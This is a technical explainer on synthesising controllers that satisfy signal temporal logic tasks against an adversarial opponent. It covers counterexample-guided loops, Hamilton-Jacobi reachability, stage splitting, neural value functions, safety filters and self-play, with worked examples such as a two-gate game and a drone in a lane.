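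1. Choose any opponent sequence w that meets the assumptions about the opponent, and start a list with it.
2. Find a plan u that satisfies the formula against every sequence on the list. If there is none, stop and report that the task is infeasible.
3. Keep u fixed and find the opponent sequence that makes ρ as small as possible.
4. If the smallest ρ is positive, return u. Otherwise, add the new sequence to the list and go back to step 2.

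Steps 2 and 3 are mixed-integer programs. Step 3 provides the guarantee, because a solver that finds the true minimum of ρ has covered every opponent sequence, including those not on the list. If step 2 is infeasible, every plan loses to at least one sequence on the list. The returned plan isn't necessarily optimal, since step 2 optimises only against opponents on the list.

In the two-gate game, suppose the list starts with "cover left". The loop picks the right gate, and step 3 then finds "cover right". No single gate works against both, so the loop ends and correctly reports that no unbreakable plan exists.

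The program in step 2 grows with every counterexample because it needs a full copy of the constraints for each one. Raman and colleagues also describe a faster version that keeps only the latest counterexample. Any plan this version returns is still valid, but the search may never stop. In the two-gate game, it would alternate between the gates forever.

Often a few counterexamples are enough, for example when the opponent can affect only an "always" requirement over linear predicates, with no "or" inside. For each predicate and time step, one opponent sequence is the worst whatever the ego agent does, because u and w enter the inequality separately. Once that sequence is on the list, every later plan satisfies the inequality against all opponents, so the loop needs at most one counterexample per predicate and time step. On the line, a single sequence is enough, because approaching at full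 speed minimises the distance at every step.

### What the first experiments tested

Raman and colleagues first applied the loop to heating one room of a building, with outside and neighbouring temperatures as the opponent. The controller planned 12 half-hour steps ahead. It had to keep the room above a comfort temperature whenever the room was occupied, using as little control effort as possible, while the surrounding temperatures could differ from their forecasts by up to 3 °F.

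The worst-case controller started heating at step 4, one step earlier than a controller that relied on the forecast, and kept the room further above the minimum temperature. Most time steps needed fewer than two passes through the loop, probably because a colder environment makes the room colder at every step, so a single sequence of outside conditions covers the worst case. Solving the program took a fraction of a second per step, and building it took longer. The thermal model had five dimensions, whereas methods that divide the state space into cells can typically handle only two or three.

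In the second experiment, two cars approached an intersection. The opponent's acceleration could differ from a reference value by less than 0.1 metres per second squared. Whenever the two cars' coordinates along their roads were within 2 metres of each other, the ego car had to stop for two seconds. It stopped after 8 seconds, about 2.5 metres from the intersection, and drove on at around 16 seconds, after the other car had passed.

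Neither experiment included a hostile opponent. The temperatures followed the forecast exactly, and the other car crossed at constant speed. The simulations measured how much performance the plans lose by being cautious, so only the proof supports the claim that they withstand the worst case. The driving formula requires the car to stop but sets no minimum distance from the other car, so a car that stopped in the other's path would satisfy it.

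### Why the loop can run forever

The loop always terminates if the opponent has finitely many sequences to choose from. It might not terminate if commands are continuous, so in that case Raman and colleagues limit the number of passes and declare the problem infeasible when they reach the limit. In a 2015 talk, Raman called the method a "semi-decision procedure". Any plan it returns is valid, but reaching the limit doesn't prove that no valid plan exists.

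Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues illustrate the problem with a continuous version of rock, paper, scissors. Each player picks a number from 0 up to 3. Numbers below 1 count as rock, numbers from 1 up to 2 as paper, and the rest as scissors. Suppose the ego agent proposes 0.5 and the opponent answers with 1.5. If the loop excludes only 0.5, the ego agent can still propose 0.51 or any of the infinitely many other numbers that count as rock.

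The loop of Raman and colleagues avoids this particular trap, since its list of counterexamples excludes every plan that one of them defeats. A list with one rock, one paper and one scissors ends the game. But a slightly different game defeats this loop too. The ego agent hides at a point u in a corridor that runs from 0 to 1, and the opponent searches at a point w. The ego agent must be more than (1 − u)/2 away from the search, so

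ρ = |u − w| − (1 − u)/2.

No hiding place u is safe, because if the opponent searches exactly there, ρ = −(1 − u)/2, which is never positive. Yet for any finite list of searches, some point close to the far end is safe from all of them. The loop therefore never ends, because it can always find another plan and the opponent can always break it.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues repair the loop with a Lipschitz bound, a limit L on how fast ρ can change as a plan or an opponent sequence changes. Suppose an opponent breaks a plan with ρ = −0.5, and L = 1. Every plan within 0.5 of it fails against the same opponent, so the loop can discard the whole region. Near the border between success and failure, ρ approaches zero and the regions shrink, so finitely many of them cannot cover all the bad plans. The method therefore enlarges each region's radius to (|ρ| + ε)/L, where the designer chooses ε.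 This may discard a plan that works, but only if its margin is below ε.

The same ε limits the number of counterexamples. In the corridor, ρ changes by at most d when the search moves by d. With ε = 0.1, the loop proposes only plans with a margin of at least 0.1 against every search on its list. A new search that breaks such a plan must be at least 0.1 away from all earlier ones. At most 11 points fit in the corridor at that spacing, so the loop stops and correctly reports that no plan has a margin of 0.1.

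This limit on solver calls becomes very large for longer tasks. If each side has one command per step with a range of 1, L = 1 and ε = 1/8, the limit grows like 8^H for each side, where H is the number of steps. This is 64 for two steps and over a billion for ten. The method can use either the worst counterexample or the first one the solver finds. Using the worst one lets the method discard larger regions, but it takes longer to find. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues leave the comparison to future work.

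If every open-loop plan can be defeated, the method builds a strategy tree, which branches on what the opponent has done. In one example, both players start at 0.5, in the rock region, and can move up by at most 1 in each of two rounds. The ego agent must not lose either round. Two opponent sequences together defeat every plan. Staying at rock defeats every plan that ends in scissors, and moving to paper and then to scissors defeats every plan that opens with rock or ends in paper.

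In the tree the method finds, the ego agent first moves to paper. If the opponent's first move is at most 5/8, the ego agent stays there; otherwise it moves to scissors. The opponent's first move could take infinitely many values, but the Lipschitz bound lets the method check them in segments of length 1/8, so the tree has finitely many branches. The abstract mentions an application to cars, but every example the paper works through is a version of rock, paper, scissors. These examples illustrate the algorithm but don't test whether it is fast enough for driving.

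### Replacing the loop with a single program

Farahani and colleagues compared CEGIS with three methods that always terminate, using a spring and damper as the test system. The controller had to bring the position from 4.2 metres to between 5 and 6 metres within 3 seconds, while disturbances of up to 3 units affected both position and velocity.

The first method computes the worst disturbance as an explicit formula in the ego agent's plan and inserts it into the outer optimisation. The second, a Monte Carlo method, draws 1,000 random disturbance sequences and finds one plan for all of them. The third uses duality, a standard result about linear programs, to turn the disturbance's maximisation into a minimisation, which merges both sides' problems into one. This conversion is exact if the disturbance is continuous, but gives a cautious upper bound if the disturbance also includes discrete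 choices.

| Method | Computation time (seconds) | Disturbances covered |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no disturbance | 23.80 | none |
| Explicit worst case | 14,648 | all in the set |
| Monte Carlo | 5,627 | all, with high probability only |
| Duality | 133.32 | all in the set |
| CEGIS | 127.54 | all in the set, if the loop ends |

The explicit method took the longest even though it planned only 4 steps ahead, instead of the 8 used in the main comparison. Duality took about as long as CEGIS and is guaranteed to finish, so Farahani and colleagues recommend it as a replacement for CEGIS. Worst-case planning still took more than five times as long as planning that ignored the disturbance. If the totals cover all 41 control steps of the run, CEGIS and duality each needed about 3 seconds per 0.1-second step, which is much too slow for real-time control on the researchers' 2014-era computer.

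Monte Carlo sampling is also the least suitable of the three against an intelligent opponent. Random sequences rarely include the one an adversary would pick, and "high probability" refers to the distribution the designer sampled from.

### What replanning adds, and when it fails

All these methods compute open-loop plans. Receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, makes them reactive by replanning after every action. Each new plan needs to cover only the opponent sequences that are still possible, so its guaranteed margin can rise as the encounter continues.

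For a task with a fixed deadline, replanning always remains feasible as long as the opponent stays within its assumed commands. The old plan worked against every opponent sequence, including those that begin with the observed move, so the controller can always fall back on the rest of that plan.

For a task without an end, in which a bounded formula φ must hold at all times, Raman and colleagues plan over twice the horizon of φ and carry recent commands forward so that new decisions remain consistent with old ones. They prove that the resulting infinite trajectory satisfies the task if every optimisation succeeds. An optimisation can fail because each step adds a requirement at the far end of the window, and the old plan has no action for it. A car that needs 30 metres to stop but plans only 20 metres ahead can satisfy every constraint until a stationary vehicle comes into view, and then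 no safe plan remains. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in a condition that the system can maintain indefinitely, such as standing still in a safe place.

The optimisation problem can also become infeasible because the opponent exceeds its assumed limits. Some controllers then relax the formula and minimise the violation, which is better than having no command but no longer guarantees that the system will complete its task.

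### Finding out why a task is impossible

An "infeasible" result from a solver doesn't show the designer which requirement to change. Ghosh and colleagues look for the source of the conflict using a feature of mixed-integer solvers, which isolates a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. Because each constraint comes from a particular part of the formula, the algorithm can trace the conflict back to the predicates responsible. It then proposes changes to their numerical limits.

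In one example, two cars start at rest, each 1 metre from the centre of an intersection, and must never both be within 0.5 metres of it. The other car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and the ego car's acceleration must stay between 1.5 and 2.5. The other car is within 0.5 metres of the centre from 0.71 to 1.22 seconds. The ego car is also there between 0.82 and 1.10 seconds, whatever its acceleration within those limits, so no allowed plan satisfies the requirement. Lowering its minimum acceleration to 0.6 would solve the problem, because it could then arrive at 1.29 seconds, after the other car has left.

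When the specification includes assumptions about the opponent, the designer can repair it by requiring less of the ego agent or by assuming more about the opponent. Ghosh and colleagues restrict the permitted changes to exclude vacuous repairs, and their algorithm finds a repair whenever one exists within those restrictions. However, the real opponent may still violate a strengthened assumption.

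The diagnosis also depends on the synthesis method. CEGIS reports infeasibility when no open-loop plan defeats every opponent, even if a reactive policy would. In the restricted rock, paper, scissors game, a repair based on open-loop plans would weaken the rules, even though a player can already win by copying the opponent's previous move.

### Newer methods and the opponents they allow

Recent work has made planning faster, but that doesn't automatically help against an opponent. Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani (2026), in *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants*, remove all binary variables. An implicant is a set of predicates at particular times that is enough to satisfy the formula. For example, always[0,1](eventually[0,2] A) has three minimal implicants: A at step 1, A at step 2, or A at both steps 0 and 3. The method first computes a rough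 trajectory from a smooth approximation of ρ. It then ranks the implicants by how close this trajectory comes to satisfying them and tries them in order, solving an ordinary nonlinear program for each.

In tests, between three and eight vehicles had to visit charging stations and then reach goals without colliding. With three vehicles, the method took 17 seconds on average, compared with 132 for a mixed-integer solver. With eight, it took 135 seconds, while the solver found a solution within 10,000 seconds in only one of ten runs. However, the planner controlled all eight vehicles, so there was no opponent.

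This method could speed up the proposal step of CEGIS, where any plan that works against the list will do. It could not safely replace the attack step, because solvers for nonlinear programs usually search locally and can miss a solution that exists. Missing a plan slows the loop down, but if the solver misses an attack, the loop returns a plan that an opponent can break.

*Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications*, by Bahari Kordabad, Nayak and colleagues (2026), includes an adversary that changes the task instead of blocking the way. A robot moves between two rooms joined by a sliding door, and the environment chooses which of several targets it must reach. A game on a finite graph determines how the robot should respond to each request, and a predictive controller carries out the motion. The controller satisfies its safety constraints for every disturbance within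 a known bound, and the robot completes the task with probability 1. The disturbances are random, and the dynamics are linear. The tasks are written in linear temporal logic, so they have no deadlines. The robot has to reach a target only if the request for that target persists, so it need never reach one if the environment keeps changing its request.

Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez also use counterexamples in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, but for a different logic, linear temporal logic with numerical data. Their specifications can state how the environment's variables change over time, for instance that a value never decreases.

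Dong, Huang and Han (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, keep the deadlines of STL and allow an adversarial environment, but give up continuous space. Their model has finitely many locations and clocks, with timers and flags that record progress on each task. The algorithm treats the problem as a fully reactive game and looks for a winning set of states, in which the robot always has an action that keeps it in the set whatever the environment does next. The output is a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that many robots already use for control. The method covers five types of formula, including reaching a place by a deadline and responding to an event in time. They tested it in simulation and on a real quadrotor with six STL requirements.

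The guarantee assumes that the environment cannot keep the robot in one location forever. The assumption sets no maximum delay, so it does not ensure that the robot meets a deadline. An opponent that blocks a corridor for 61 seconds and then leaves satisfies the assumption, but a robot that had 60 seconds to get through has failed. To rule this out, the designer has to include the longest possible delay in the model so that the algorithm can count it against the deadline.

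## How does reachability analysis compute the worst case?

Reachability analysis works backwards from the end of a task and computes the worst-case result for every starting state at once. The optimisation methods search forwards from a single starting state, so a fully reactive plan needs a tree of moves and replies. Many branches of this tree pass through the same states, and for simple tasks, the best way to continue from a state doesn't depend on how the two sides got there. Reachability analysis can therefore solve the rest of the game once for each state and step, then reuse the answer.

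### One step at a time

Let q(x) be the margin by which state x meets a safety rule, and r(x) the margin by which it lies inside a goal region. The value V(x, k) is the best ρ that the ego agent can secure from state x over the steps from k to the final step T. As before, the opponent can react to the ego agent's current command but not to later ones. The value of moving on to the next step is therefore

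N(x, k) = max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k+1).

If the task is only to keep the safety rule, ρ is the smallest q from now on. This is the current q or the smallest later one, whichever is lower. Neither side can change the current q, so their commands affect only the later part:

V(x, k) = min{ q(x), N(x, k) }, with V(x, T) = q(x).

If the task is to reach the goal, ρ is the largest r from now on, and the minimum becomes a maximum:

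V(x, k) = max{ r(x), N(x, k) }, with V(x, T) = r(x).

A third task is to reach the goal while keeping the rule until then. The ego agent can count the goal as reached now or carry on, but it has to meet the rule now in either case:

V(x, k) = min{ q(x), max{ r(x), N(x, k) } }, with V(x, T) = min{ q(x), r(x) }.

Suppose a drone must stay within 3 metres of the centre of a lane, so q(x) = 3 − |x|. At each step, it can move up to 1 metre to either side, and then the wind pushes it by up to 2 metres. The recursion gives these values:

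| Steps left | At the centre | 1 m off | 2 m off | 3 m off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

For example, a drone that is 2 metres off with one step left should move to 1 metre off. The wind can then push it to 3 metres, where q is 0. The bottom row shows that no policy can keep the drone in the lane for three steps against the worst wind, wherever it starts.

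With three commands per side, each state needs nine evaluations per step, or 450 for a 50-step task. This total grows linearly with the number of steps, whereas the tree grows exponentially.

### The equation in continuous time

As the steps become shorter, the recursion turns into a differential equation. Over a short time δ, the value changes by about δ(∂v/∂t + ∇v·f), where ∇v lists the slopes of v in each state direction. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, write the equation for reaching while avoiding in a form equivalent to

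min{ q − v, max{ r − v, ∂v/∂t + H } } = 0, where H = max over u of min over w of ∇v·f(x, u, w).

At the final time, v = min{q, r}. This is a Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, partly named after Rufus Isaacs, who founded the theory of differential games. Each term has a counterpart in the recursion:

- H is the rate at which motion changes the value when the ego agent tries to raise it and the opponent tries to lower it.
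- ∂v/∂t is the effect of having less time left. Where neither q nor r determines the value, ∂v/∂t + H = 0, so the value stays constant while both sides play optimally.
- r − v stops the value from falling below the goal margin that the ego agent could claim now, as long as the safety rule allows it.
- q − v keeps the value from exceeding q, because no later move can undo a violation now.

Removing r gives the equation for avoiding, min{ q − v, ∂v/∂t + H } = 0, and removing q gives the equation for reaching, max{ r − v, ∂v/∂t + H } = 0.

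In a continuous version of the lane, the drone moves at up to 1 metre per second and the wind pushes it at up to 2. The solution is v = 3 − |x| − (T − t). At a fixed position, the value rises by 1 per second as the deadline approaches, but the wind's net advantage lowers it by 1 per second, so the two cancel. This formula agrees with the table everywhere except at the centre, where it is 1 higher if any steps remain. In the step-by-step game, a drone at the centre has to move before it knows which way the wind will push, and can't correct its position until the next step. In continuous time it can respond immediately.

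The solution has a kink at the centre, where its slope doesn't exist. Value functions often have kinks, so mathematicians use viscosity solutions, which are generalised solutions that still make sense there. Margellos and Lygeros (2009) proved in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* that the value of a game with a goal and a safety rule is the unique continuous viscosity solution. Some earlier formulations had a discontinuous H, which made them hard to solve numerically.

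Margellos and Lygeros first considered a system that had to be in the goal at the final moment. To let it arrive earlier, they gave the controller an extra input between 0 and 1 that multiplies the speed of the whole system. Once the system reaches the goal, the controller can set this input to 0 to keep it there until the end. They applied the method to two aircraft that had to pass through assigned regions of airspace on schedule, in wind, without coming into conflict.

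The value function also provides a policy. At each state and time, the ego agent chooses the command that attains the maximum in H. In the lane, this means steering towards the centre.

### Why larger formulas need more care

Chen, Tam and colleagues showed in *Signal Temporal Logic meets Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2018) that the three values are the worst-case ρ of "always" for avoiding, "eventually" for reaching, and "until" for reaching while avoiding. For a time window such as eventually[20,30], the goal exists only between seconds 20 and 30. *Online Control Synthesis for Uncertain Systems under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) also links "until" and "always" to reachable sets under disturbance.

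A single trajectory's ρ for "φ and ψ" is the smaller of its ρ for φ and its ρ for ψ, but this rule doesn't hold for worst-case values. Suppose a drone has 15 seconds to visit two pads, each 10 seconds away in opposite directions. It can reach either pad, so both worst-case values are positive, but it can't reach both. In general, the worst-case value of "φ and ψ" is at most the smaller of the two separate values, so using that smaller value can wrongly predict success.

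Taking the larger value for "φ or ψ" can wrongly predict failure. In an example from Hirsch and colleagues, a point moves along a line at speed u + d. The ego agent chooses u from 0 to 1, and the opponent chooses d from −1 to 1. The point starts at −2, and the ego agent wins if the point passes between −1 and 1 at any time, or if it is below 1 after four seconds.

The opponent can prevent the first outcome by always choosing d = −1, which keeps the point at or below −2. It can prevent the second by always choosing d = 1, which moves the point to at least 2. But it can't prevent both, because a point that ends at 1 or above must first cross the region between −1 and 1. The ego agent therefore always wins, even though the value of each outcome on its own is negative.

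Chen and colleagues avoid conflicts by keeping the full set of controllers that can still satisfy each subformula, instead of committing to one. They then compute the next subformula using only controllers from that set.

### Splitting a task into stages

Reachability analysis can often work through a nested formula from the inside out. For eventually[0,10](always[0,5] A), it first finds every state from which the system can stay in A for five seconds, then every state from which the system can reach one of those states within ten seconds. *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications* (Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas, 2023) builds a tree of such sets for systems without an opponent.

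To build the tree, the method first replaces some formulas with stricter ones. For example, "always (A or B)" becomes "always A, or always B", which excludes a path that moves from A to B. Any solution the method finds is still valid, but it may miss others.

The same idea works with margins. Suppose the ego agent must reach a first goal while keeping a safety rule, then complete a second stage. The calculation has three steps:

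1. Compute the value V₀(x, t) of the second stage for every state and time at which it could begin.
2. Replace the first goal's margin r with min{ r, V₀ }, so that reaching the goal counts only if the ego agent can complete the second stage from there.
3. Solve the problem of reaching this new goal while keeping the first stage's safety rule.

Without an opponent, this gives the exact value. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues proved that it is also exact against an opponent if postponing the second stage never makes the whole task easier. Let J₀(s) be the ρ of the second stage when it begins at time s on a given trajectory. The condition is that for all s₁ ≤ s₂,

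min{ smallest q up to s₁, J₀(s₁) } ≥ min{ smallest q up to s₂, J₀(s₂) }.

The condition matters because the split requires a guarantee, when the second stage begins, that it will succeed. The formula requires only that the finished trajectory contain some moment at which the second stage could have begun successfully, even if the outcome was still uncertain at that moment.

The difference disappears if the ego agent never gains by counting a later time as the start of the second stage. The opponent can then follow its best strategy for the first stage until the ego agent first reaches the goal with a large enough margin, and switch to its best strategy for the second stage.

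### When splitting gives the wrong answer

Hirsch and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a point that only the opponent can move, so dx/dt = d with |d| ≤ 1. The point starts at x = 0 at time 0, and the task has two stages:

- First, the point must be below 1.5 at some moment between seconds 1 and 2, or below 2.75 at some moment between seconds 3 and 4.
- Then it must reach a moment between seconds 4 and 5, at any position. From the end of the first stage, an obstacle covers every position up to 1.5 between seconds 2 and 3, and the point must not touch it.

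The task succeeds whatever the opponent does. Just after second 1, the point is at most slightly above 1, so it always meets the first goal in the early window. If it then stays above 1.5 from second 2 to second 3, it misses the obstacle and succeeds. Otherwise, it is at or below 1.5 at some moment in that interval, so it can't be above 2.5 at second 3 and meets the first goal in the late window, after the obstacle has gone.

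The split still returns failure. In the early window, the opponent could still keep the point below 1.5 and make it hit the obstacle, so the second stage has a negative value and the window doesn't count. The opponent can avoid the late window by always choosing d = 1, which puts the point at 3 or above by then. But a point moving up at that speed also misses the obstacle, so the early window would have been enough. The split is wrong because it lets the opponent use both strategies, although they can't be combined in a single run.

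This kind of error can only make the value computed by the split too low. One half of the proof shows that the true value is at least the computed value, and that half doesn't use the condition about waiting. The ego agent can therefore complete the task whenever the computed value is positive. If the condition fails, the task may still be possible even when the computed value is negative.

When a task allows goals to be reached in any order, an ego agent without an opponent can compare all possible orders and choose the best. This method can fail against an opponent. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) describes a game in which the opponent can decide which of two goals the ego agent reaches first but can't prevent it from reaching both. The ego agent can therefore always complete the task, even though it can't guarantee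 either order.

The remedy is to let the order depend on what happens. For two goals with margins r₁ and r₂, the new goal is

max{ min{ r₁, value of reaching goal 2 }, min{ r₂, value of reaching goal 1 } }.

After the system reaches either of the two goals, it only needs to be able to reach the other. For five goals, the corresponding method computes one value function for each non-empty set of remaining goals, 31 in total. Comparing fixed orders would involve 120 orders.

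In *Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) do compare all fixed orders, but they assume no disturbance. They note that their method might reject a feasible mission when there is a disturbance, and the game with two goals shows one way this can happen.

### Which tasks the theory covers

The delivery task requires the drone to reach the pad and to avoid the no-fly zone and the other drone both before and after the delivery. This kind of task always meets the condition about waiting, because the safety rule applies until the end no matter when the second stage begins. The designer first computes the value of staying safe until the deadline, then counts the pad as reached only if the drone can stay safe from there. Ordinary "until" would be too weak, because it stops requiring safety once the drone arrives. Hirsch, Sharpless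 and Herbert describe a similar issue in drug dosing, where a drug can reach toxic levels in the kidneys after achieving its therapeutic goal.

| Task | Exact split against an opponent? |
|---|---|
| Reach a goal and always keep a safety rule | yes |
| Reach goals in a fixed order, with a rule that never becomes stricter | yes |
| Reach goals in any order under one rule | yes |
| Reach one goal within 40 seconds or another within 60 | yes, by splitting at second 40 |
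| Reach goals in a fixed order, with a stricter rule after the first | not in general |
| Reach a region at any time and then stay for five seconds | not in general |
| Return to a region every three minutes | not among the proven cases |

*Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks* gives an example of a task with two deadlines. Two warehouse robots share a floor, and either the faster one must reach a shelf within 60 seconds or the slower one within 40. After second 40, only the faster robot can complete the task. The first calculation finds the value of the game from second 40 onward, and the second uses that value as the final condition for the period before. No condition about waiting is needed, because the switch happens at a fixed time that neither side can influence. In one simulation, the slower robot couldn't arrive in time and was blocking the faster one, and the computed policy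 moved it out of the way.

Staying in a region for five seconds is harder, because the period can begin at any time and a later start may be easier. The split is safe, but it may reject states from which the ego agent would succeed. *Robust STL Control Synthesis under Maximal Disturbance Sets* (2024) also works operator by operator to find the disturbances a task can tolerate, and it can require the system to stay in a region longer than necessary.

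### The cost of a grid

The standard numerical method stores v on a grid of states, whose size grows exponentially with the number of state variables. This is called the curse of dimensionality. Two cars with five state variables each (two for position, and one each for heading, speed and steering angle) have ten together. At 100 points per variable, the grid has 100^10 = 10^20 points. With four bytes per point, storing v at a single moment would take 400 million terabytes.

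Reachability analysis handles long horizons well, unlike mixed-integer planning, but its grid is usually too large when the state has more than about five or six variables. Splitting a formula into stages doesn't shrink the grid, because each stage still needs a value function over the full state.

Using relative coordinates can reduce the number of variables without losing accuracy. If the task only concerns the distance between the cars, their absolute positions and headings don't matter. Three variables describe the relative position and heading, and four more describe each car's speed and steering angle, which leaves seven variables and 10^14 cells. For simpler cars with only a position and heading, the number of variables falls from six to three, and the grid has a million cells, which a laptop can handle.

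This reduction doesn't work for the delivery task, because the pad and the no-fly zone are fixed to the ground. A designer could still use relative coordinates for the separation rule and compute the other requirements separately, but taking the smallest of the resulting values could wrongly predict success, as with the two pads in opposite directions.

### Replacing the grid with a neural network

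DeepReach, which Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin introduced in 2020, trains a neural network to solve the equation. At each training step, it picks random states and times, measures how far the network is from satisfying the equation there, and adjusts the network to reduce the error. Because DeepReach needs no grid, Bansal and Tomlin could apply it to problems with nine and ten state variables, including collision avoidance among three vehicles.

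The network lacks the grid method's guarantee that the error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. A small average error in the equation doesn't limit the error in v at any particular state. If the true value is −0.1 and the network returns 0.1, the ego agent may enter a state from which the opponent can defeat it.

Choi and colleagues solve the problem on a grid, then train their network to reproduce the solution, with an extra penalty whenever it rates a failing state as successful or nearly so. The penalty makes such errors less likely but can't rule them out. The trained network is much faster to evaluate than the baseline method, so a system can use it to check feasibility during a mission. But the training data still has to be computed on a grid, so the method doesn't remove the limit on the number of variables.

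Other methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. ISAACS, published by Kai-Chieh Hsu, Duy Phuong Nguyen and Jaime Fernández Fisac in 2023, trains one network to control the ego agent and another to produce the worst disturbances. A third network, called the critic, estimates the value of the game between them. The researchers tested ISAACS on a simulated race car with five state variables, few enough to compare the result with a grid solution. A 2024 successor controlled four-legged robots with 36 state variables, far too many for a grid solution. However, the trained adversary may not produce the strongest attack, so a policy that withstands it has no worst-case guarantee.

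*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (So, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) extends reinforcement learning to tasks with several stages. It starts from a method that splits a temporal-logic formula into a graph of simpler value functions, which a program can learn without a grid or a model of the dynamics. That method is for systems without an opponent.

Testing can recover a statistical guarantee for a learned policy. If 1,000 simulations from randomly chosen states all succeed, a designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy fails from at most 0.3% of states. But the simulations must use a particular opponent, and the result doesn't extend to a stronger one.

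### Overriding an unsafe policy

A value function can also supervise another policy, for example one that a company has trained to deliver parcels quickly. Before the ego agent carries out a command u, a safety filter computes

Q(x, u, k) = min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k+1),

the worst-case value after that command. If Q is at least zero, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the largest Q.

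Suppose the drone is 1 metre to the right of the lane's centre. With one step remaining, it can stay where it is or move 1 metre to the left, because either way the wind can push it no further than the edge. With two steps remaining, the filter allows only the move to the left. If the drone stayed where it was, the wind could push it to the edge on the first step and out of the lane on the second.

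So and colleagues build filters for whole temporal-logic tasks. Their Q depends on the history as well as the current state. They prove that if the task is still possible, the filter keeps it possible whatever the supervised policy proposes.

Keeping a task possible doesn't ensure that the system ever completes it. So and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two states, 0 and 1, and must eventually reach state 1. It can move there at any step, so staying in state 0 never makes the task impossible, and a filter would let it stay there forever. A deadline solves this problem because the filter must eventually reject the command to stay in state 0. So and colleagues prove that the filter ensures completion if every "until" in the formula has a deadline, including any "until" implicit in an "eventually".

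In a test of the filter, a small quadrotor called a Crazyflie had to reach a worksite within 50 time units, collect a key before passing through any door, keep visiting a wood store and a saw, and avoid obstacles. The policy that the filter supervised steered the drone only toward the worksite. The drone crashed or became trapped when it had no filter or one that enforced only obstacle avoidance. It met the specification when the filter enforced the whole task. But some of these requirements have no deadline, so the proof about deadlines doesn't cover this test.

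The experiment also had no opponent. The drone moved between cells of a known grid, and its own commands determined the next cell. In another demonstration, two simulated agents had to stay exactly two cells apart, but the filter controlled both. So and colleagues leave games to future work. Against an opponent, each Q would need a minimum over w, and the method for splitting the task would have to remain valid.

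Another approach replaces the grid with a symbolic proof. *Hybrid Game Control Envelope Synthesis* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) uses differential game logic, a language for games that combine discrete choices with continuous motion. In one example, the controller must keep a position x above zero while the environment decides how long x changes at speed v. Before each period of motion, the controller can add a value a to v any number of times, or subtract 1 from v and choose a new a. The method finds that the controller can win if x > 0 and either v ≥ 0 or a > 0, and derives which choices are safe in each situation. The result holds for all real numbers, with no grid or approximation error, but the algorithm must find an invariant, a condition that stays true each time the game repeats. The logic proves that the controller can win but doesn't compute a margin such as ρ, and a designer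 has to model any deadline with an explicit clock.

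## How can a policy be learned by playing against itself?

Self-play trains two policies against each other in simulation, one for the ego agent and one for the opponent. A program repeatedly searches for an opponent policy that lowers ρ and an ego policy that raises it. Self-play needs neither a grid of states nor linear dynamics, so it can handle vehicles that the methods described so far cannot. But each search is approximate, so the resulting policy may fail against attacks the program did not find.

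### Learning with a finite list of commands

*Enforcing Signal Temporal Logic Specifications in Multi-Agent Adversarial Environments* (Muniraj, Vamvoudakis and Farhood, 2018) applied this idea to STL tasks. It models the problem as a game between two teams, with finitely many states. The defending agents maximise an objective that enforces the formula, and the adversarial agents minimise that objective. The program is not given the probabilities of moving between states and has to learn from experience. According to Bozkurt and colleagues, the method adds past states to the current one to give the policy the memory it needs, much as Aksaray and colleagues did without an opponent.

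The algorithm extends minimax Q-learning, which Michael Littman introduced in 1994. Littman's version keeps a table of numbers Q(x, u, w). Each one estimates the final result if the ego agent chooses u and the opponent w in state x, and both play well afterwards. When the simulation moves from x to x′, the program updates the entry:

Q(x, u, w) ← (1 − α) Q(x, u, w) + α (r + V(x′))

Here r is the reward for the step and α is a small learning rate. V(x′) is the minimax value of the game whose payoff table has entries Q(x′, u, w). If x′ were the two-gate game, the program would solve the 2-by-2 table and get V = 0.2. Muniraj and colleagues use a neural network to estimate the entries, and they tried the method in one simulated case study.

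This approach becomes impractical when commands are continuous. A car has two commands, steering rate and acceleration. With ten levels for each, a side has 100 possible combinations, so every state has a payoff table with 10,000 entries, and the program must solve such a table for each update. A drone with three commands would need a million entries. Using fewer levels makes the tables smaller but the control cruder. Yang and colleagues say this loss of control performance is why minimax Q-learning has mostly been used with discrete commands. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* trains agents with continuous actions to cope with changes in their opponents' policies, but not for temporal-logic tasks.

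### Responding to an average

STLGame does not use payoff tables. The agents may observe only part of the state, and neither receives a reward until the end of the horizon, when the program can compute ρ.

To find an equilibrium, Yang and colleagues use fictitious play, a method that George Brown proposed around 1950. In every round, each side computes a best response β to the other side's average policy π, then adds this response to its own average:

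π(k+1) = k/(k+1) · π(k) + 1/(k+1) · β(k+1)

The formula keeps the weights of all policies equal. When a third policy joins two that have a weight of 1/2 each, the formula multiplies their weights by 2/3, so all three end up with 1/3.

In the two-gate game, both sides can start by tossing a fair coin, which counts as the first entry in each average. The ego agent's best response is to go left if the opponent has covered left less than 60% of the time, and to go right otherwise. The opponent's best response is to cover left if the ego agent has gone left more than 40% of the time.

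| Round | Ego agent's response | Opponent's response | Ego average: goes left | Opponent average: covers left | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | – | – | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | left | cover left | 75% | 75% | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | cover left | 50% | 83% | 0.67 |
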